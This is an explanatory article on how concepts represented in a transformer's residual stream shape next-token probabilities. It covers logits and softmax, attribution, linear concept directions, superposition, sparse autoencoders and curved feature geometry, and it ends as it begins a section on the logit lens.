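# How concepts held together in a transformer's residual stream shape its next-token predictions

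## From the residual stream to a distribution over next tokens

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Most current language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream. The network's layers add to this vector one after another. The next-token probabilities depend only on the finished vector at the last position and on a few fixed weights.

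That last vector can therefore carry many things at once, including the topic of the text, a remembered fact, several candidate answers, a word planned for later in the sentence and an estimate of what sort of document this is. Each of these can simultaneously make some continuations more likely and others less so. Simple arithmetic explains part of how they combine into a single set of probabilities, but experiments are needed to work out the rest.

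### Tokens, layers and the running sum

The vocabulary consists of tokens, such as common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. *VASAE* (2026), a paper on labelling directions inside models, gives the dimensions of two widely studied open models. OpenAI's GPT-2 small has 12 layers, a residual stream of 768 numbers per position and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per position and 128,256 tokens. In Llama, a vector of about four thousand numbers therefore determines the scores of more than a hundred thousand tokens.

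The model first looks up a stored vector, the embedding, for each token in the text. This embedding is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer then adds two vectors to the stream, one from attention and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

Attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights for that position and every earlier one, and the weights sum to one. It multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a fixed matrix, takes the weighted sum, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that one pair of matrices determines which positions get weight, and a separate pair determines what the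 head copies from them. In a text that begins "She left the cheque at the", a head at the final "the" could put most of its weight on "cheque" and so add information about money to the vector used to predict the next token.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It has a few thousand neurons or more, each with a stored input vector and a stored output vector. Each neuron takes the dot product of its input vector with the current stream (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products), passes that number through a non-linear function, and adds its output vector to the stream, scaled by the function's output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common reading of this as a memory lookup, in which the input vector detects a pattern in the text so far and the output vector is what the model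 adds when that pattern appears.

Write hₗ for the residual stream at one position after layer l. Then, as Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write it in slightly different symbols,

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attentionₗ + MLPₗ

where attentionₗ is the summed output of the layer's heads and MLPₗ is the output of its MLP. Follow the equation back from the last layer to the first, and the final vector turns out to be the embedding plus every attention output and every MLP output along the way. The residual stream is a running sum.

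Layers only add to the residual stream, so a layer can remove an earlier layer's output only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. A plausible reason is that space in the stream is limited. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and models fit in more features than there are dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

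The equation omits one step. Attention and the MLP each rescale a copy of the stream to a standard size before processing it. In most current models this doesn't change the stream itself, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) explains, and the vector grows longer with depth as each layer adds to it.

Some transformers use a more complex residual stream than a plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, built by the Chinese company DeepSeek, that widens the stream into several parallel vectors. Each layer takes a weighted mixture of these vectors as input and adds its output back to them, with a separate weight for each. Another matrix mixes the vectors with one another. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of this type with four streams, and they note that most interpretability methods assume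 a single stream and do not transfer directly. When they deleted two of the four streams, restoring one undid 58 to 84 per cent of the damage on average, depending on the pair. The streams overlapped considerably in function but were not interchangeable. Almost everything known about how concepts affect next-token predictions comes from single-stream models and may need revision for designs like DeepSeek's.

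### Logits, softmax and odds

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and passes the result to the output. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the average of the entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which the Llama and Qwen models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then multiply each entry by a learned weight. Because the division removes the vector's original length, essentially only its direction affects the prediction.

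Next comes the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's vector with the normalised stream is that token's logit, a score that can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b))

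Here z(a) is the logit of token a, and the sum runs over every token b in the vocabulary. The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to one. The program then either draws one token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most probable one. It appends that token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next position.

Divide one token's probability by another's and the sum cancels:

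p(a) / p(b) = exp(z(a) − z(b))

The odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits. Adding d to one token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by exp(d), which is about 2.7 for one unit, 7.4 for two and 20 for three. The resulting change in the token's probability depends on its starting probability. One extra unit takes a token from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent, from 50 to 73, or from 99 to 99.6.

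Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the next-token probabilities, because the differences between logits stay the same. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the example of a sentence that begins "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" are both likely. Raising both logits equally doesn't favor either word, but a slight change in the difference between them can change which word is more likely.

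An internal contribution therefore affects the next-token prediction only if it raises or lowers the logits of some tokens relative to others. We call such a contribution "pressure." A contribution that raises every logit by five units is not pressure, however large it is inside the network.

Pressure also matters more between tokens that are likely to come next. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens contains about eight billion pairs, and nearly all of them are pairs of tokens with almost no chance of coming next. Xu measures the shift in the predicted distribution with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. For small changes, Xu shows that this is approximately half of a sum over all pairs, in which each pair contributes the squared change in its logit difference times the product of its two probabilities. If "cup" and "glass" each have a probability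 of one half, raising one logit by a small amount ε and lowering the other by ε gives a KL divergence of about ε²/2. The same change between two very unlikely tokens gives roughly zero.

In ten open models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, Xu altered the final vector along the 5 per cent of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These alterations moved the logits less than random ones of the same length, yet on average they changed the prediction several times as much, because the leading candidates differ from each other along those same directions. The effect varied widely, and in some models the prediction changed more than under random alteration in only about half of the documents. Still, the total distance that an intervention moves the logits is a poor guide to whether it changes the prediction.

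### An invented example

We can return to the opening "She left the cheque at the" and pretend that the vocabulary has only three tokens: bank, office and river. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the rest of the residual stream gives these tokens logits of 1, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 2.72, which total 12.83, so the probabilities are 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. Office is the most likely, perhaps only because people often leave things at offices.

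Now suppose an attention head has brought over a "money" concept from "cheque", which adds 3 to the logit for "bank", 1 to that for "office" and nothing to that for "river". A "workplace" concept, from earlier mentions of colleagues and desks, then adds 1 to the logit for "office" only.

| State of the stream | Logits: bank, office, river | Probabilities: bank, office, river |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1, 2, 1 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |
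| With "money" (+3, +1, 0) | 4, 3, 1 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 |
| With "money" and "workplace" (0, +1, 0) | 4, 4, 1 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 |

The money concept raises the logit of *office*, but the probability of *office* falls from 0.58 to 0.26 because the logit of *bank* rises by two units more. The odds of *office* against *river* increase from 2.7 to one to 7.4 to one, and *river* loses most of its probability although its logit doesn't change. Someone looking only at the probabilities would conclude that the money concept works against *office*, which is the opposite of what the logits alone suggest. A statement about pressure therefore has to name the tokens being compared.

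The same caution applies to the word "suppress". If the money concept had added 2 to bank, 0 to office and −1 to river, it would have seemed to suppress river. But the probabilities would have been the same, because each of these numbers is one less than the original.

The order of the concepts doesn't matter either, because each one multiplies the odds by a factor. Adding the workplace concept first would have raised "office" to 0.79 and lowered "bank" to 0.11, and adding the money concept would then have produced the same tie.

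All of this happens before the model samples a token. When "bank" and "office" each have a probability of 0.49, both concepts are present in the same vector. If sampling then picks "office", the text reads "She left the cheque at the office", and a reader can't tell from it that "bank" was equally likely.

### Direct and indirect contributions

The example treats each concept as a ready-made addition to the logits. In a real network, part of a concept's effect does take this form. The final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so the logits are also a sum if we set normalisation aside for now. Each attention head, each MLP and the original embedding contributes one term, which is its output multiplied by the unembedding. This term is the component's direct contribution, and computing it is called direct logit attribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall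 facts, uses this method to measure the direct effect of individual components. The difference between a component's direct contributions to two tokens' logits is its direct pressure between those tokens.

The embedding's term is the simplest. It goes from the current token to the output without passing through any layer, so it can reflect only which tokens tend to follow the current one. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack".

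But whatever a component adds to the stream is also part of the input to every later layer. Ferrando and colleagues show this with a model of a single layer. With x for the embedding, A for the attention output and U for the unembedding, its logits are

A·U + MLP(A + x)·U + x·U

The attention output affects the logits directly through the first term and indirectly through the middle term, where it changes what the MLP computes. A money signal could point in a direction that favours no token over any other, and so contribute almost nothing to the logits directly, while neurons in later layers respond to it and add something that favours "bank". Direct logit attribution would then attribute the effect to those neurons and not to the signal that activated them.

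The indirect part is also harder to measure. The MLP is non-linear, so its output doesn't split neatly into a share due to A and a share due to x. Researchers instead use experiments such as path patching, in which they replace A in one of the two places it appears, leave it unchanged in the other, and observe how the logits change.

Normalisation makes even the direct part approximate. Elhage and colleagues left it out of their account to simplify the mathematics, but in a working model every component's output is divided by a scale that depends on the whole vector. Suppose, in two dimensions, that one component contributes (3, 0) and another (0, 4), and for simplicity that normalisation divides their sum, (3, 4), by its length, 5, to give (0.6, 0.8). Direct attribution credits the first component with 0.6 on the first axis and nothing on the second. But removing that component leaves (0,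 4), which has length 4 and normalises to (0, 1). The second entry rises from 0.8 to 1, even though the second component's contribution is unchanged, because the vector is now divided by 4 instead of 5.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much keeping the old normalisation scale changes estimates of each attention head's direct effect in GPT-2 small. To calculate the true direct effect, they subtracted the head's output from the final vector, normalised the result with its new scale, and measured the change in the logit of the correct next token. The usual attribution keeps the old scale. Over 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens, the two measures differed by 49 per cent of the typical size of the effect, with a 95 per cent interval from 30 to 66 per cent.

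They then fine-tuned a version of the model with a fixed constant in place of the variable scale. The discrepancy in this version was zero, though the model's average prediction loss on a filtered test set rose modestly, from 2.79 to 2.88. A copy that received the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation showed a discrepancy of 58 per cent, so fine-tuning alone does not account for the improvement.

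The 49 per cent error is for single logits. Some of it may be a shift common to all tokens, which would cancel in the difference between two logits, so the figure does not directly apply to the odds between two tokens. Still, the error is large enough that direct attribution in an ordinary model is better used as a first indication of which components matter than as a measurement.

### Experiments and kinds of model

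Most of the evidence on what the residual stream holds and what it does comes from a few methods. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text, such as whether its sentiment is positive, from the model's internal vectors. In ablation, researchers set a component's output to zero or to its average over many texts and measure how the prediction changes. Steering adds a chosen direction to the stream or holds the strength of that direction at a fixed value. Activation patching copies an internal vector from a run on one text into a run on another. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, patching a single MLP output changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

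A successful probe shows that a vector contains information, but not whether the model uses it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a well-known case that addresses both. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet whose activation correlates with mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and even with pictures of it. When they held the direction at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction evidently affects the output, but this experiment doesn't show how much it contributes at its ordinary strength.

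Ablation can overstate or understate a component's importance. Setting a vector to zero can put the network into a state that it never reaches on real text, and the damage may then reflect that unusual state more than the importance of the component. Later layers also sometimes compensate for a missing component, an effect called self-repair, so a small change in the output does not prove that the component contributed little.

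Results can also depend on whether a model has been post-trained. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into something like an assistant. For *DeepSeek-V4*, this meant fine-tuning on selected examples, then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, and finally distillation, which trains a single model to match the output of several specialists. Post-training changes the weights, and so changes which tokens are likely after a given text. Both kinds of model turn the final vector into a sampled token in the same way, through the unembedding and softmax.

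## Latent concepts as directions, and many of them in one vector

In the invented cheque example, an attention head could add "money" to the residual stream. The stream is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama's version, and no single number stands for money. The most common account is that a concept is a direction in the space of possible vectors, and the model's state is a sum of many such directions, each with its own strength. Much of the evidence fits this account, though days of the week and character counts fit it less well.

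### Two meanings of "latent concept"

In statistics, a latent variable influences the data but isn't observed directly. For text, examples include a film reviewer's opinion and the nationality and age of a memoir's narrator. These variables are part of the process that produced the text, and they exist whether or not a model reads it. In research on language models, "latent concept" can also mean a component of the model's activations, such as a direction whose strength rises when the text is in French.

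A model's activations may not represent a hidden variable at all. For example, if the narrator's age never helps predict the next token, tracking it doesn't reduce the training loss. When the text leaves the variable uncertain, the activations may encode a probability for each possible value instead of a single value. Researchers who claim that a model represents a hidden variable therefore need to find a component that tracks it.

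A latent concept in either sense differs from a token. A text can be in French without containing the word "French", and the language changes the probabilities of thousands of tokens. A concept also differs from a neuron, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things and one concept usually involves many neurons. A topic label is only a name a person gives a direction after reading texts that activate it, and one label can cover different things. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) gives the example of gender. One study tested whether a direction leads from "king" to "queen", while another looked for gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question, and". Finding a direction for one does not establish a direction for the other.

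### The linear representation hypothesis

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), a paper on extracting concept directions, gives the hypothesis in a common form:

h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and position, and b is a vector that is the same for every text. Each v is a unit vector that represents a concept, and its coefficient α is the strength of that concept in the current text. The directions are nearly orthogonal, so the dot product of any two is close to zero. The dot product of h − b with v measures the concept's strength, and adding (α′ − α)v to h changes that strength from α to α′.

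This form doesn't specify how to tell whether a particular v represents a concept such as gender. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) noted that researchers had used "linear representation" to mean several things. Some meant that word pairs such as man–woman and king–queen all differ in the same direction. Others meant that a linear probe can read the concept from the model's vectors, or that adding a vector can change only that concept. They defined these ideas precisely and proved how they are connected.

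A concept here has two values, such as male and female, and can vary while the rest of the output stays the same. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and language are causally separable, because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

Write h for the final normalised stream and u(a) for the unembedding vector of token a. A concept has a linear representation among the output tokens if there is one direction g such that, for every pair of words that differ only in that concept, the difference between their unembedding vectors is a positive multiple of g:

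u(queen) − u(king) = c·g, with c > 0

The multiple c may vary from pair to pair. Since the log-odds between two tokens equal the difference between their logits,

log [p(queen) / p(king)] = h·(u(queen) − u(king)) = c(h·g)

Changing the single number h·g therefore shifts the odds of "queen" against "king", "woman" against "man" and every other such pair in the same direction. In this sense g works as a probe, though it can differ from one trained on ordinary text. If the French texts in the training set were mostly about men, a trained probe for French could also respond to maleness, but a direction computed from word pairs would not.

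Steering requires a direction on the context side. "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" give different probabilities for female words but, ideally, the same probabilities for every causally separable concept. Suppose h changes in the same direction, s, for all such pairs. Park and colleagues prove that s·g is then positive for the concept's own g and zero for the g of any causally separable concept. Adding s to the stream therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves the odds of "King" over "king" unchanged.

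The directions s and g need not be the same, because only dot products between h and the unembedding vectors affect the probabilities. Doubling the first entry of every h and halving the first entry of every u would leave every logit the same but change the angles between concept directions. The training objective therefore does not determine whether two concepts are orthogonal. Park and colleagues resolved this by choosing a way of measuring angles, estimated from the covariance of the unembedding vectors, that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. Under this measure, s and g coincide.

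Other linear properties survive such a change of coordinates, since parallel vectors stay parallel. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a more general theorem. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds in either all or none of the models that produce the same output distributions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as equivalent.

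Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, including verb forms, capitalisation and four pairs of languages. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the held-out pair pointed the same way. The pairs aligned with the direction far better than random word pairs did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part.

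They also steered the model on the text "Long live the", where "king" was the most likely next word. As they added more of the male-to-female direction, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. By then "lady", "woman" and "women" had entered the top five. The direction makes female words in general more likely, including those that fit the sentence badly, such as "women".

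Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the definitions to concepts with no natural opposite, such as whether a word names an animal, and estimated representations of more than 900 such concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the orthogonality reported in both papers occurs "practically everywhere, even at places they should not". Lee and colleagues add that even random concepts are nearly orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions. These criticisms weaken orthogonality as evidence that the model has separated two concepts, but they do not affect the steering result or the finding that word pairs share a direction.

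A more serious limit is that the theorems cover only the last layer, just before the unembedding, while most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle of the network. In one study that Lee and colleagues cite, probes and steering for properties such as truthfulness and refusal worked best at layer 15 of 28. Nobody has a good explanation for this mismatch. A concept may not even have a single best layer. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) tracked seven concepts through the layers of 35 models and found that the separation between contrasting texts often peaked at several depths.

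For these reasons, Lee and colleagues want anyone who claims linearity to specify a model, a layer, a concept and a set of texts. The choice of concept can determine the result. In a small model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the probes instead tested whether the piece belonged to the player about to move.

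### Why next-token training can produce fixed directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows how training to predict the next token can make "queen" and "king" differ in the same direction as "woman" and "man", even though nothing in the architecture forces them to.

In the paper's simplified picture of language, a set of yes-or-no concepts underlies every text. A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open. Each possible next token corresponds to one complete combination of values, so "king" means royal and male, and "queen" means royal and female.

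Suppose that, whenever the context leaves gender open, the odds of female against male are the same for every pair of words. A model that has learned these odds correctly must satisfy

h·(u(queen) − u(king)) = h·(u(woman) − u(man))

for every such context. Subtracting one side from the other shows that h has a dot product of zero with the difference between the two bracketed vectors. If the contexts supply enough different values of h to cover the whole space, only the zero vector has this property. The two bracketed vectors must then be equal. If the contexts cover only part of the space, the two vectors agree within that part, and the argument leaves the rest undetermined.

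The assumption of equal odds holds when the concepts are statistically independent, but in real text they rarely are. Jiang and colleagues therefore give another argument, based on contexts that determine the concept. If the text has established that the ruler is a woman, "king" should have a probability near zero, so the log-odds of "queen" against "king" must be very large and positive. After a text about a man, they must be very large and negative. For each word pair, the model is in effect solving a classification problem in which the difference vector, here u(queen) − u(king), must separate female contexts from male ones.

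As gradient descent minimises the relevant loss, the separating vector keeps growing, and its direction converges to the one that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. If the context vectors are fixed, this direction depends only on them, so the vectors for all word pairs end up pointing the same way. Jiang and colleagues also prove a version in which the context vectors are trained at the same time. In that version, the change in h from a male to a female context lines up with the difference between female and male word vectors, so a context that establishes the concept pushes the prediction towards the matching tokens.

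The proofs isolate one part of the training problem, and the joint version requires the vectors to start orthogonal and equal in length. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. In LLaMA-2, the researchers compared the same sentences in different languages. The change in h from French to Spanish aligned best with related differences between words, as the theory predicts, but much less closely than in the simulations. The researchers suggest that some abstract concepts may need more than one dimension.

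How often two things occur together in the training data also seems to matter. Lee and colleagues describe work on GPT-J and OLMo that found a linear relation for common pairings, such as a country and its capital, but not for rare ones, such as a company and its chief executive. The theory explains why training is likely to produce linear directions, but it does not guarantee one for any given concept.

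### More concepts than dimensions

If concept directions had to be exactly orthogonal, a vector of 4,096 numbers could hold only 4,096 concepts. Superposition avoids this limit, but each active concept then adds some noise to the measurement of the others.

We can calculate the noise for random directions by rotating the space so that one of two unit vectors lies along the first axis. Their dot product is then the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's 4,096 entries add up to one, so a typical entry has a square of 1/4,096 and a size of 1/64, or about 0.016.

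Now suppose that 51 concepts are active, each with a strength of one, and take the dot product of the stream with one of their directions, v:

v·h = 1 + (50 small overlaps)

The overlaps are as often negative as positive, so they partly cancel. Their squares add up to about 50/4,096, so their sum is typically about √(50/4,096) ≈ 0.11 in size. The measurement therefore gives roughly 1 ± 0.11 for a concept that is present and 0 ± 0.11 for one that is absent. With a threshold at 0.5, about three in a million absent concepts would seem to be present.

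The noise grows with the number of active concepts. It is 0.35 with 500 of them and as large as the signal with 4,096. One unusually strong concept can add as much noise as many weak ones, since a concept of strength 7 adds about 0.11 by itself. Noise is also higher in narrower models. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, 50 other concepts produce noise of about 0.26.

In 2022, a group at Anthropic led by Nelson Elhage used a toy model to study whether a network would adopt such a scheme. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) later adapted the model. It receives a list of n feature strengths, most of them zero, compresses them into a vector of m numbers, with m much smaller than n, and is trained to recover the original list. Without a non-linear function at the output, superposition causes too much interference to bring any benefit. With a function that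 sets negative values to zero, the model can learn a negative offset that cancels small amounts of noise. Superposition then helps, provided that few features are active at once and that no small group of them is far more common than the rest.

Trained directions aren't random, and training could in principle arrange them to overlap less. But Liu and colleagues cite a mathematical bound showing that when there are many more directions than dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least about 1/√m. For 4,096 dimensions this is again 1/64. Such an arrangement can therefore prevent unusually large overlaps, but it can't make the typical one much smaller.

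Liu and colleagues used this fact to explain why a language model's loss, its average prediction error, falls in a regular way as the model grows. With little superposition, the toy model stored only the most common features, so the loss depended on how often the others appeared. With strong superposition, it stored nearly all the features, and the loss came from their overlaps. Errors in the recovered list are proportional to the overlaps, and squared overlaps average about 1/m, so doubling the width m halves the loss. This held for a wide range of feature frequencies, though the loss fell faster when a few features were much more common than the others.

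The researchers then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Squared overlaps between unembedding vectors roughly followed 1/m, where m is the model's width, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted 1/m. This match supports the theory but doesn't prove it. The toy model has no transformer layers, and unembedding vectors correspond to tokens rather than concepts. Wider models in these families are also generally deeper, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of width.

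### Sparse autoencoders and what they miss

Superposition makes it hard to discover which directions a model uses, because there are more of them than dimensions and each text activates only a few. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations to find them. In the notation of Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, it has an encoder matrix E and a decoder matrix D. For an activation x, it computes a list of feature strengths and then a reconstruction:

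f = ReLU(E·x), reconstruction = D·f

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is a direction in the residual stream, and there are usually many more columns than the stream has dimensions. Training minimises

‖x − D·f‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the number of features active at once, though in practice researchers replace this count with a smoother quantity that gradient descent can minimise. After training, they look at the texts that activate each feature and try to label it. An early example, from a small Pythia model, was a feature that responded to words beginning with "w".

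Researchers partly choose how many features are active on each token. A larger λ gives fewer active features, and a common variant keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained autoencoders with 50,000 features on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, and set k to 250 in one experiment and 1,024 in another. Like the 50 in the calculation above, these values do not measure how many concepts the model holds at once. If 1,024 random directions were all active at strength one in 4,096 dimensions, the noise would be half the size of the signal. Large values of k are plausible only if most of the active features are weak or if the model arranges their directions well.

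The reconstruction is never perfect. One of Claflin's autoencoders explained 86.4 per cent of the variance in the activations and had a reconstruction error of 0.14. An autoencoder limited to 250 active features had an error of 0.37.

The missing part affects the output more than its size suggests. Claflin replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured the change in the next-token distribution. This change was about three times as large as the change from a random error of the same size, in line with an earlier finding of 2 to 4.5 times. As with Xu's changes to the final vector, the direction of an error can matter more than its length. A list of active features that looks nearly complete can therefore still omit something that strongly affects the next token.

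Most of the missing part may consist of ordinary directions that the autoencoder failed to learn. Henry describes a later study by Engels and others in which a fixed linear function of the activation predicted more than 90 per cent of the size of the error. Claflin reached a similar result by training a second network to predict the error from the active features. The network's correction reduced the error by 23 per cent, and linear combinations of features accounted for 95.5 per cent of that correction.

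The remaining 4.5 per cent came from products of features, which a sum of directions cannot express. Claflin attributes this to the stream encoding how concepts combine as well as which ones are present, so that "surprise" with "birthday" means something different from "surprise" with "diagnosis". In a version that trained all the parts together, the non-linear part alone reduced the distortion of the next-token distribution by 8.6 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for the linear part.

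To test the idea, Claflin varied the strength of one combined feature and measured the logits of formal and casual words with high or low emotional content. The effects of formality and emotion were not additive (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence because it comes from one feature out of 7,500, chosen for its sensitivity to these same conditions. An ordinary direction for casual, emotional language could produce the same pattern. Non-linear combinations may well exist in the residual stream, but in these measurements they make up a small part of it.

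### Circles and curves

Lee and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are directions, from a strong form, in which all of them are. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can count as one of the exceptions. The strong form is easier to test, and Engels and colleagues looked for a counterexample to it.

They looked for features that need at least two dimensions and do not split into simpler parts. A circle qualifies because neither coordinate alone identifies a point and the two depend on each other. Latitude and longitude would not qualify, because you can infer little about a place's longitude from its latitude, and two separate directions can represent them. Breeds of dog would not qualify either, because each breed could have its own direction and no two would be active for the same animal.

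Engels and colleagues grouped the features of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions and plotted what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

They then tested whether the models use the circles by asking questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On months, Llama got 143 of 144 right. GPT-2 has the circles but failed at both tasks, so having them doesn't show that a model can calculate with them. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the starting day to a different point on the circle and set the rest of that token's vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire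 vector. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit was on average 2.58 higher than the original's, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to one in favor of the new answer.

The circle contradicts the claim that every concept has a single direction, but the stream can still be a sum, because the circle lies in a flat plane and the model can add it to everything else. Engels and colleagues therefore proposed a revised hypothesis, in which the stream is a sum of many small subspaces that barely overlap, some with one dimension and some with more.

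They also suggested that positions between two days might have meaning. "Very early on Monday" moved the representation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found little sign that the model uses these positions. When they moved the representation steadily around the circle at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the output barely changed near each day and then switched quickly between days. Times of day did shift the representation, but by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with at least 44 degrees between neighbouring days, and the words "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

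The gaps between days on the circle also stayed empty when a sentence left the day uncertain. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the representation stayed in line with one of the days and moved towards the centre. It was 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre when both days were equally likely than when the day was definite. On this evidence, the weekdays look much like seven separate directions in a shared plane, with a strength that reflects how definite the day is. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are discrete, and that a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

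The number of characters in a line of text is much closer to a continuous quantity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to add up the token lengths in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit.

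A linear probe predicts the character count from the stream with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. However, the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, not along a single direction whose strength grows with each character. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. Ten features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder cover the curve. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and two are active at a time for most counts. All ten features represent parts of one quantity, so the number of features in such a dictionary can overstate the number of concepts.

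Gurnee and colleagues explain why a straight line would work badly. To keep neighbouring counts distinguishable, the model would need a vector for a count of 150 that was about 150 times as long as the vector for a count of one, and normalisation would then remove most of that difference in length. Giving each count its own orthogonal direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions keeps all the vectors at a similar length and still separates neighbouring counts. It also lets an attention head rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up, slightly offset, with the curve for the line width, so that the head responds when the line is nearly full.

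The curve affects the output. When the researchers removed the six dimensions, predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. In a sentence whose next word was "aluminum", they could change whether the model broke the line by substituting in the average vector for a different character count. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a weaker effect from a similar experiment, in which removing a helix for the character count at layer 5 had little effect at familiar line widths and increased the error only as the lines became longer. A model can evidently have a clear geometric representation of a quantity at a layer without always depending on it there.

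The geometry becomes simpler near the end of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces with only moderate curvature. In the sum of the two vectors, a flat boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. Gurnee and colleagues used this boundary to predict line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91, meaning a randomly chosen line break scored higher than a randomly chosen non-break 91 per cent of the time. Some of the remaining errors occur because the model predicts the wrong next word, and so the wrong length.

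## What the middle layers hold before a token is chosen

A probe can find only concepts that a researcher thought to look for, and a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of directions that someone must label. A lens avoids both problems by turning a middle-layer vector into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. If "Mars" ranks near the top at a position where neither the text nor the next token contains the word, the vector probably holds information about Mars. The list's reliability depends on how the lens accounts for the layers it skips.

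### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, ignores the remaining layers. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding directly to hₗ, the residual stream after layer l:

z(a) = u(a) · norm(hₗ)

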